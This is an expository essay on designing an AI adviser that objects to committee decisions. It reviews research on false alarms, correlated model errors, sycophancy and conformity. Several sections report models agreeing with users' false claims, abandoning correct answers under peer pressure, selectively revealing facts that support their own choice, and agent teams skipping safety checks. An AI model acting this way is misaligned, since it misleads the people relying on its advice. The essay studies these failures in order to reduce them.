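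False alarms seem to do particular harm. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. The resulting false alarms can reduce trust, slow people's reactions and make them respond less often. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) distinguishes two effects: false alarms make people less likely to act on an alert, and missed events make them less likely to assume all is well when the system is silent. For a committee, the second effect may be welcome, since members who don't trust the adviser's silence have more reason to keep checking for themselves.

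False alarms don't always make people slower to respond to later warnings or more likely to ignore them. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 warnings that aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded. Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar, so they can quickly see whether a warning is true. If an adviser gives reasons that committee members can check as quickly, its false objections may do less damage.

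People also ignore good alerts. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of AI Consult, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. In an earlier study that OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Before that study's main period, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The share fell to 20% only after Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. A committee that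 installs an adviser without agreeing on how to answer its objections may likewise leave many of them unanswered.

### A quota, a constant critic or a threshold

A committee could avoid estimating probabilities by giving the adviser a fixed quota, such as one objection per meeting. This limits interruptions and makes them predictable, but the number of errors varies between meetings. If a committee makes ten decisions per meeting and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 35% of meetings will contain no errors, and the adviser will have to object to a sound decision. Another 26% will contain at least two errors, and the adviser will have to leave at least one unmentioned.

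A constant critic objects to all 200 decisions, so it misses none of the wrong ones. If members took it as seriously as the calibrated adviser, they would correct eight wrong decisions and overturn 18 right ones. In practice they would probably discount its objections, which would reduce both numbers and make lost time the main effect.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) provides the best evidence on when an adviser should object. The study asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People first gave their own estimate, and some then saw an algorithm's. In one group, a second model trained on earlier participants' answers showed the algorithm's estimate only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's. The study scored accuracy as one minus the squared error,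 so higher scores are better.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | Adopted it exactly when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | not applicable |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

People made more accurate decisions with selective advice than with constant advice, even though they saw it for only 37% of defendants. They also followed advice far more often when it was rare, even if its timing was random, and within the random group, those who received less advice followed it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. But rare advice given at random left people no more accurate than constant advice did, so scarcity doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the formula, scarcity raises b as well as a, so an adviser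 that rarely speaks has to be more careful about what it says.

People who received selective advice rated fewer harmless defendants as high-risk than people who always saw the estimate (23% instead of 38%), but they missed more of the defendants who broke the terms (51% instead of 42%). A committee that cares mainly about missed dangers might therefore prefer constant advice. The participants also worked alone and received a number rather than an argument, so the experiment only indirectly supports setting a threshold for when a committee's adviser should object.

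An adviser can have options between speaking and silence. Penda first tried red warnings alone, then added yellow ones for problems that didn't justify an interruption. A committee's adviser could likewise put a minor doubt in a written note. Suppose a note changes a wrong decision 20% of the time and a right one 3% of the time, and its burden on the committee is only 0.2 units. With L and M still at 100, a note is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.14. Speaking aloud is better than a note only when p exceeds 0.33, so having the option of a note raises the threshold for interrupting.

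An adviser should also limit how often it repeats an objection. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) proposes "snoozing", which suppresses further alerts for a time after the first, and reports that this can often remove false alarms without missing more events. Once the committee has answered an objection, an adviser could similarly withhold it until new information raises the adviser's estimate.

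### Choosing the moment

Once the estimate has crossed the threshold, the adviser still has to choose when to speak, and language models tend to speak too soon. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people who had just finished a group chat to mark where they would have welcomed a useful message from an AI. When 15 models had to place the messages as the chat unfolded, they chose a participant's ideal moment 19.0% of the time, spoke before any participant would have wanted the message 46.4% of the time, and almost never spoke too late. Their recorded reasoning nearly always included relevance and hardly ever the option of waiting. People who had not been in the chat did slightly better at the same task.

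People may welcome an interruption that isn't useful, but waiting has risks too. Penda found that if AI Consult responded only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and were uncomfortable taking it back. In a committee, the adviser can avoid both problems by speaking between the private judgments and the discussion, as suggested earlier. After that, it should speak only if something new pushes its estimate over the threshold.

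### When the disagreement is about values

Everything so far assumes that later evidence can show the leading option to be wrong, but some disagreements are about values. Suppose a tumour board agrees that surgery gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years but will probably destroy their voice, and that radiotherapy gives a 62% chance and will probably preserve it. One member favours surgery and another favours radiotherapy because they disagree about how much keeping the voice matters. No later scan can show which of them was right. If the adviser said there was a 40% chance that surgery was the wrong choice, the number would look like a forecast, but nobody could check its calibration.

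Likewise, two members of an investment committee can agree that a purchase has a 30% chance of losing half its value and still disagree about whether to accept that risk, because their risk appetites differ. To tell such disagreements from factual ones, the adviser can ask whether members would still disagree if they accepted the same facts and forecasts. If they would, it should describe the competing positions and who holds them, without stating a probability of error. On the tumour board, it might say, "Dr Lind puts more weight on survival, and the specialist nurse on keeping the voice. The file doesn't record what the patient wants." It should attribute only positions that people have stated openly, since naming who wrote a private note would expose the member whom the privacy was meant to protect.

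Most real disputes involve both facts and values. The adviser can challenge the 70% survival figure, giving a probability and a reason, and leave the choice between survival and voice to the board and the patient. *Jarvis* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes an AI that speaks up in group conversations when the group has missed or misstated a fact the AI can verify. An adviser can also treat a value judgment as a fact once someone with authority has made it. If the fund's rules forbid risking more than 5% of its capital on one company, or the patient has refused surgery in writing, the adviser can object that the leading option conflicts with that decision.

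The threshold depends on value judgments. L and M represent how much worse it is to miss an error than to abandon a good plan, and committee members may disagree about this as strongly as they do about any case. The committee should therefore set L and M before it knows which decisions they will affect, and the adviser should supply only p.

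## Giving the adviser a view independent of the committee

The adviser's estimate of p helps most when it is high for a decision the members think is safe. If the adviser misses the same problems they do, its estimate will be low just when they need a warning. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that hospitals should therefore judge an AI tool by both its accuracy and how much its errors overlap with their clinicians' errors.

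Suppose a committee makes 200 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. Two advisers judging the same decisions would also get 20 wrong each, and each objects whenever it disagrees with the committee.

| | Adviser with the committee's blind spots | Adviser with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong together with the committee | 15 | 2 |
| Correct objections | 5 | 18 |
| False objections | 5 | 18 |

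Both advisers are right 90% of the time, and half of each one's objections are correct. If members act on 40% of correct objections and 10% of false ones, as before, the independent adviser prevents 7.2 wrong decisions and causes 1.8, while the other adviser prevents 2 and causes 0.5. If members acted on correct and false objections at the same rate, neither adviser would improve the committee's record.

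### Counting independent voices

Overlapping errors also limit what a committee gains from consulting several advisers. Suppose n advisers estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance v, and r is the average correlation between two advisers' errors. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent advisers would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

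**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

Five advisers with r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent advisers. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 1.7 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

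Other researchers have found similar overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The table applies the formula to each result.

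| Study | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of voices |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.39 | 9 models count as 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 21 combinations count as 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.59 | 30 answers count as 1.7 |
| Spiro | 0.77 | 3 models count as 1.2 |

Many of these models are now out of date, but better ones may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more overlap in their errors, even when they came from different developers.

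### The sixteen-model study

Many committee decisions have no known correct answer, so nobody can calculate how far the advisers' errors overlap. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much the texts written by different AI models differed. Sixteen models from ten families assessed 15 fictional psychotherapy patients, 30 times each. Another model turned each assessment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which the researchers used to calculate how similar any two assessments were.

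They then combined the similarities into a Vendi score, which is 1 if all sixteen texts are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. For two texts with similarity s, the calculation uses the shares (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed, and the score is e raised to the entropy. If s is 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the score is about 1.4.

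The sixteen models scored 1.69 on average. Sixteen texts from a single model scored 1.43, so using different models added only about a quarter of a voice, or perhaps slightly more. These scores aren't comparable with the formula's results because they measure how similar the texts are, not how similar the errors are. Two assessments of the same patient can use similar language and still recommend different treatments. The score was also no higher for patients whom the team's psychotherapist had written to allow several interpretations, so it may miss differences that a committee would care about. The result can depend heavily on the measure. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that the same 32 models counted as about two votes by their errors, but as four to six and a half by another measure.

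If a committee consults several models and treats the one furthest from the rest as its dissenter, a model can gain or lose that role merely because someone changes the other models on the panel. GPT-4o was the furthest from the others in 67% of runs in an earlier panel of three, but in 20% in the panel of sixteen.

### Where people and models differ

A single adviser's usefulness depends on how far its errors overlap with the members' errors, and the evidence on this is more encouraging. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older models on 2,133 written cases. A physician gave the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, depending on the model, and a model did so in 31% to 51% of the cases a physician missed.

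In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models and a majority of experts judged 89 pitches for management research. Only the models were right about 32, and only the experts were right about 13. Both were wrong about 20, close to the 19 expected if their errors were independent.

A committee can still fail to benefit from such differences. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people scored 62.5% and an AI scored 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Somebody who always knew which to believe would have scored more than ten points higher than either. The methods the researchers tried for choosing between the answers improved little on the AI's score.

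Forecasting looks less promising, which matters for investment committees. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. They also proved, for a simplified model of such decisions, that a person who is unsure how good an AI is can still be certain to gain from it if its forecasts have some minimum value and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the gain is guaranteed only if the AI's forecasts are good enough, or the person's poor enough, to compensate. Prompting the models to be contrarian or to look for what others had missed reduced the correlation, but made it negative in only one of 12 tests. Designers will probably achieve more by changing the information the adviser receives than by telling it to think differently.

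### Answering before it sees the members' views

The simplest change is to have the adviser record an answer before it sees anyone's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, an early report of the diagnosis trial mentioned earlier, tested an AI with 70 clinicians. Some gave it only the case. Others also pasted in their own answers, which the AI was instructed to consider only after analysing the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first and 48% when it answered second. An instruction to think independently is therefore a weak safeguard if the model already has the members' answers.

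Seeing those answers can also help a model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When a model first saw an expert's list that included the correct diagnosis, it was 20.4 percentage points more likely to include that diagnosis in its own list. When the expert's list left out the correct diagnosis, the model was 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, and 29.8 points less likely for GPT-4o.

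The gain is larger than the loss, but it arose when the clinician had already listed the right diagnosis, so hearing it repeated would have added little. When the clinician had missed the diagnosis and most needed an independent view, the AI's accuracy fell. Lopez and colleagues recommend that an AI that tends to conform be asked for its view before it sees anyone else's. For cases where it has to see a member's view first, they found that adding a statement that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested, without reducing the benefit of expert input.

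The main drawback of a blind answer is that members may know facts that aren't in the file. A nurse may know, for example, that a patient has become too frail for surgery since the last report. The adviser could therefore answer once from the file and again after members have added facts but not preferences. The system should save both answers so that the chair can see what changed. Members can write their private notes while the adviser prepares its first answer.

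### Reading the original documents

An adviser that answers first can still repeat the presenter's mistakes if it has read only the presenter's summary. If an investment memo leaves out a customer contract that is about to end, the members and the adviser will all overlook it. An adviser that has the original documents may find a fact that the whole committee has missed. For example, an adviser with a map could have told Kennedy's group how far the Bay of Pigs was from the mountains.

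None of the studies above compared an adviser that read original documents with one that read a summary. The documents may be long, out of date or contradictory, and a good presenter knows which ones matter. An adviser without that guidance may raise problems that somebody has already solved. The adviser could make its first estimate from the documents, then check its concerns against the summary.

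Better documents also can't remove errors caused by the difficulty of a case. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than expected by chance. They also cite a study of mammograms in which the abnormalities that radiologists found hard to diagnose were also hard for AI.

### Using a different model

If the presenter drafted the proposal with an AI, the adviser could run on a model from another family. The evidence that this makes errors more independent is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so two models from the same family would count as 1.3 independent voices and two from different families as 1.5. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three pairs whose errors overlapped most combined models from different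 developers, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

There is still a reason not to have a model check its own draft. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Using a checker from a different model family is a sensible precaution if it is about as good, but a much weaker model would make more false objections.

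A committee with enough past cases can instead choose models by their results on those cases. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two in each panel with models whose answers were less alike. By one measure, this raised the effective number of voices by 25% to 56%, and the panels became slightly more accurate.

### Retrieving past cases that went badly

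The adviser could also search for similar decisions that turned out badly. This could remind members of failures they have forgotten, or tell them about ones from before they joined. Cases from other organisations would probably add more, since members are less likely to know them. None of the studies above tested this, and it could make the adviser alarmist.

Suppose a fund has bought 100 companies, ten of which failed. Six of the failures depended on two large customers, as did 30 of the successes. Only six of the 36 companies with this weakness failed, or 17%, but an adviser that retrieves only failures will find the weakness in 60% of them, which sounds alarming. The adviser should therefore retrieve similar cases whatever their outcome, and report how many failed before describing the failures.

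### Building the objection with a team of agents

When the file is large, a designer might divide it among several AI agents, with one reading the scans, another checking the guidelines and a third writing the objection. This adds little independence if they all run on the same model, and important problems can go unnoticed because no agent is responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents had to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

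In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

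Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped with some models. The most reliable solution was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change anyone's work. Naming a responsible agent without written requirements also helped, but less consistently. In a second experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals. Teams of an older Claude model produced more ethical proposals than a single agent did once the teams had an independent ethics lead.

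A team of agents that prepares objections should likewise have one member responsible for deciding whether the leading option might be wrong. That agent needs access to all the documents and the power to send work back. The designer should write down which errors the committee considers serious. But Srinivasan and colleagues measured how agents balanced conflicting goals, not whether their advice improved a committee's decisions. They also used single agents as the standard for the teams to match, so it makes sense to start with one agent and add others only if it can't handle the documents.

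### How independence is lost

All these precautions can fail before the meeting starts. Suppose four of the seven members of an investment committee privately ask a model about a purchase, and the adviser runs on the same model. The model overlooks a problem, the four members write notes in favour, and the adviser has no objection. The chair sees five favourable views, but if the four members simply followed the model, r is 1 and the five views count as one. Having the adviser answer first doesn't help, because the members have already read the model's answer.

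Members could therefore state in their private notes whether they consulted an AI, which one, and whether they did so before or after forming a view. The chair could then give less weight to agreement among people who used the same model, and run the adviser on a different one. Members could easily ignore a ban on private use, and the chair would no longer know who had consulted which model.

It is unclear how much private use of AI has affected people's judgments so far. Spiro studied 179 questions on a forecasting website that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. After adjusting for forecasts' tendency to improve over time, Spiro found no significant movement towards the models' answers. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models. Busy committee members may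 rely on a model more. They can also share its biases without consulting it. Before ChatGPT, the forecasters' errors already followed a pattern across five topics much like that of the models' errors, perhaps because models learn from what people write.

Independence can also decline after a committee has checked for it. Amoei and colleagues warn that an update can make a model more accurate on average while shifting its errors to the cases that clinicians get wrong. They recommend a new audit after every major update. Showing that errors are independent takes many cases, however. In their example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, or 15 cases. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected rate, and collecting more cases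 if the result is uncertain. Even a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A committee with 200 past decisions therefore can't prove that its adviser is independent, but it could detect an overlap as large as the one in the example.

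## Training the adviser to hold and to change its view

An adviser that forms its own view can still abandon it as soon as members push back, and if it always does, it adds nothing to what the committee already thinks. But it should stop objecting once a member supplies the fact that settles the matter. The adviser therefore has to recognize when pushback gives it good reason to change its view, and the usual way of training language models makes that harder.

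### Why models learn to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the reward model learns to favour agreement.

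*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score one unit higher than corrections. With β = 1, the model will agree 54% of the time after training. If it had agreed 1% of the time before training, the figure would rise to only 2.7%. Training therefore increases false agreement most where the model was already unsure, as it will be on a committee's hardest cases.

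Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

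People who rate an AI's answers may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Committee members rating their own adviser would be in that position. Members' ratings were also a poor guide in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, so a designer shouldn't train the adviser on such ratings.

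Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of one unit would bring the model back to 30%. They proved that a penalty of the right size stops training from adding sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the model had before this training.

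Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. The models gave up between 17.1% and 73.6% of their correct answers. When a model had answered wrongly, it corrected itself 54–64% of the time if the researchers supplied a reference note with the evidence, but only 40–56% of the time if they presented the same note as the user's opinion. A committee member who wants to correct an adviser should therefore point it to the document itself. Larger models may do better, but a designer should measure that before relying on it.

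### Resistance and receptivity

An adviser to a committee usually faces several people who agree with one another. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied this situation with 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading scripted statements attributed to other models. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; GPQA, a harder multiple-choice test in science; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. The table shows how many correct answers each kind of pressure reversed.

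| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A majority was wrong, but one peer was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four were wrong and said they were certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four were wrong and gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

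When models abandoned an answer under unanimous pressure, they switched to the peers' answer between 84% and 89% of the time, so the pressure did more than confuse them. A single correct dissenter helped the models resist, as a truthful partner helped Asch's subjects. Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. Some of the models' correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. But four peers also reversed answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer, 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

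On MMLU, individual models' conformity rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% and had no relation to their number of active parameters. Models gave in less on subjects they knew better, with a correlation of −0.92 between average accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects.

These results concern resistance, how often a model keeps a correct answer when the group states a wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo also measured receptivity, how often a model gives up a wrong answer when the group states the right one. With no remedy, resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, and receptivity was 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3%. They then tried six remedies, all changes to the model's instructions. The table gives the change in percentage points.

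| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
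| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

The first five remedies required an immediate answer, and they mostly increased resistance by reducing receptivity. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, their results and those without a remedy fell close to a single downward line (R² from 0.80 to 0.90). Hussain and Nielbo had designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off by telling the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but its results fell on the line too. A model that must answer immediately has only its own answer and the peers' answer to go on, so it cannot distinguish a wrong group from a right one. An instruction can make the model give its own answer more weight, but it will then do so whether the group is right or wrong.

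Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is right when it disagrees with the committee. Suppose exactly one of them is right each time, and let x be the share of disagreements in which the adviser is right. On MMLU, Reflection then gains 7.9x and loses 15.3(1 − x), so it helps only if x is above 15.3/23.2, or 66%. If the adviser and the committee were equally accurate and made independent errors, x would be 50%, and Reflection would make the adviser's final answers worse. On SimpleQA, where the models gave in to almost anything, Reflection helps if x is above 44%.

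Letting models reason step by step before answering was the only remedy that improved both measures, and it did so only on some questions. In the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that mainly require recall, neither changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across the three tests, which weakens the evidence, although an independent rater who knew only their written rule classified 56 of the 57 the same way. GPQA questions can also be worked out in principle, but these models rarely managed it, and reasoning improved one measure while worsening the other, as the instructions did.

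For a committee, this suggests that reasoning will help the adviser check whether a purchase would breach a loan agreement, but not recall how often a rare complication occurs. The adviser needs to look that up. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or calculation tool to improve both measures, but they have not tested this.

### When discussion can rescue a wrong majority

The scripted peers in that study couldn't change their minds. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modelled teams in which every AI agent can. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement. Three rates determine what happens when the agents disagree:

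- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalisation rate, a, is how often an agent that has done this also adopts the answer privately.
- The net correction rate, g, is how much more often open disagreement moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Suppose nearly the whole team is wrong and only a small share, Z, is privately right. In the next round, the team loses a fraction ca of these correct agents, because they withhold their answer and then adopt the majority's. The fraction 1 − c that speaks up brings a net gain of g each. The share that is right therefore becomes

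Z × (1 − ca + (1 − c)g)

It grows when (1 − c)g > ca, which means that

**c < g / (g + a)**

With g = 0.2 and a = 0.6, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If agents withhold 10% of the time, the correct minority grows by 12% per round, since 1 − 0.06 + 0.18 = 1.12. If they withhold 40% of the time, it shrinks by 12% per round. If a were only 0.2, the threshold would be 0.5, because more of the agents that went along would keep their own answer and could still state it later.

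Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models on a hidden-profile task. Teams of five agents chose between two job candidates, and every finding counted equally. A briefing that all the agents read contained three findings favoring the weaker candidate and one favoring the stronger. Most agents' private notes added one for the weaker and two for the stronger, so these agents saw a 4–3 advantage for the weaker candidate. In each of three rounds, the agents made a public recommendation and could reveal one note. The researchers also asked each agent for its private answer.

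Agents withheld more when their instructions stressed team cohesion, and less when the instructions said that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. The further a team's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less the team gained from discussion compared with an immediate vote. The pattern also appeared on two of three other tests. In a separate experiment with four models, the researchers replaced every public statement with the majority's answer, and the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. Replacing the statements with the agents' private answers helped only one model, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

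The formula is better at ranking teams than at predicting their results. It underestimates how often a team recovers when someone reveals a decisive fact, and the measured withholding rate includes agents that had changed their private answers because of new evidence. The formula also describes a small correct minority in a large group, not one adviser among seven people. But a designer can prevent withholding by having the system show the committee the adviser's saved first estimate whenever it crosses the objection threshold. The adviser could still adopt the majority's view later, so it needs training as well.

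### Why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in the other

Mansuri and colleagues also found that switching reasoning off, or down to the lowest available setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models they compared. This seems to contradict Hussain and Nielbo, but the tasks differed in what a model could work out alone. A mathematics question contains everything needed to answer it, so a model can check the majority's answer by reasoning. In the hiring task, an agent that correctly counted the findings it could see would usually choose the wrong candidate. The majority's answer then matched the agent's own count, and reasoning gave the agent more grounds to adopt that answer.

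Reasoning models also tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right candidate. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that does not reason first, revealed more of the decisive notes and gained more from discussion, although it used the facts less well once they were shared. Hussain and Nielbo could not have observed this problem, because their models had no private facts to share.

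This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it directly. Researchers could test it by giving agents all the notes at the start and comparing the agents' results with reasoning on and off. Until then, it makes sense to let the adviser reason but to separate reporting facts from reaching a conclusion. The adviser could list the facts for and against the leading option, including those that weaken its own case, and ask members for any that are missing before it estimates the probability of error.

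### Models that give in can still represent their first answer

A model that gives in may still have the information behind its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open-weight models questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then its capital as Madrid. Three scripted peers then gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, without mentioning Spain or Italy.

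Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activity with a method that estimates which words a model is close to producing. In models that had given in to the majority, the original intermediate step was among the 100 most likely words more often than an unrelated step was. The difference was 85 percentage points in one model, 22 and 24 in two others, and 3 in the fourth. When the researchers hid the model's earlier answer, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four. The models could therefore still work out the step from the question while stating the majority's answer.

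Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often models gave in. The rate rose from 8% to 89% in one small model and also rose in two others, but it fell from 90% to 71% in the fourth. A designer should probably keep the adviser's first answer in view during the discussion, after checking that this makes the chosen model give in less often.

These results are a reason not to treat an adviser's concession as proof that the members were right. When the adviser withdraws an objection, it should name the fact that changed its estimate, such as "The lender has agreed to extend the loan", so that the committee can check it, rather than just say "I see your point". The results don't show that a model privately believes its first answer. When the researchers let the models debate freely, the answers they read from internal activity were mostly no more accurate than the stated ones, so a chair shouldn't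 use such readings to overrule what the adviser says.

### Training on paired cases

A designer can teach an adviser when to give in by taking past cases with known outcomes and writing two versions of each discussion. The members favour the right option in one version and a wrong option, with equal confidence, in the other. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a simple form of this, with 1,000 training pairs built from trivia questions. The preferred response agreed with users who were right and corrected users who were wrong. Including both kinds of user keeps the model from learning to disagree every time.

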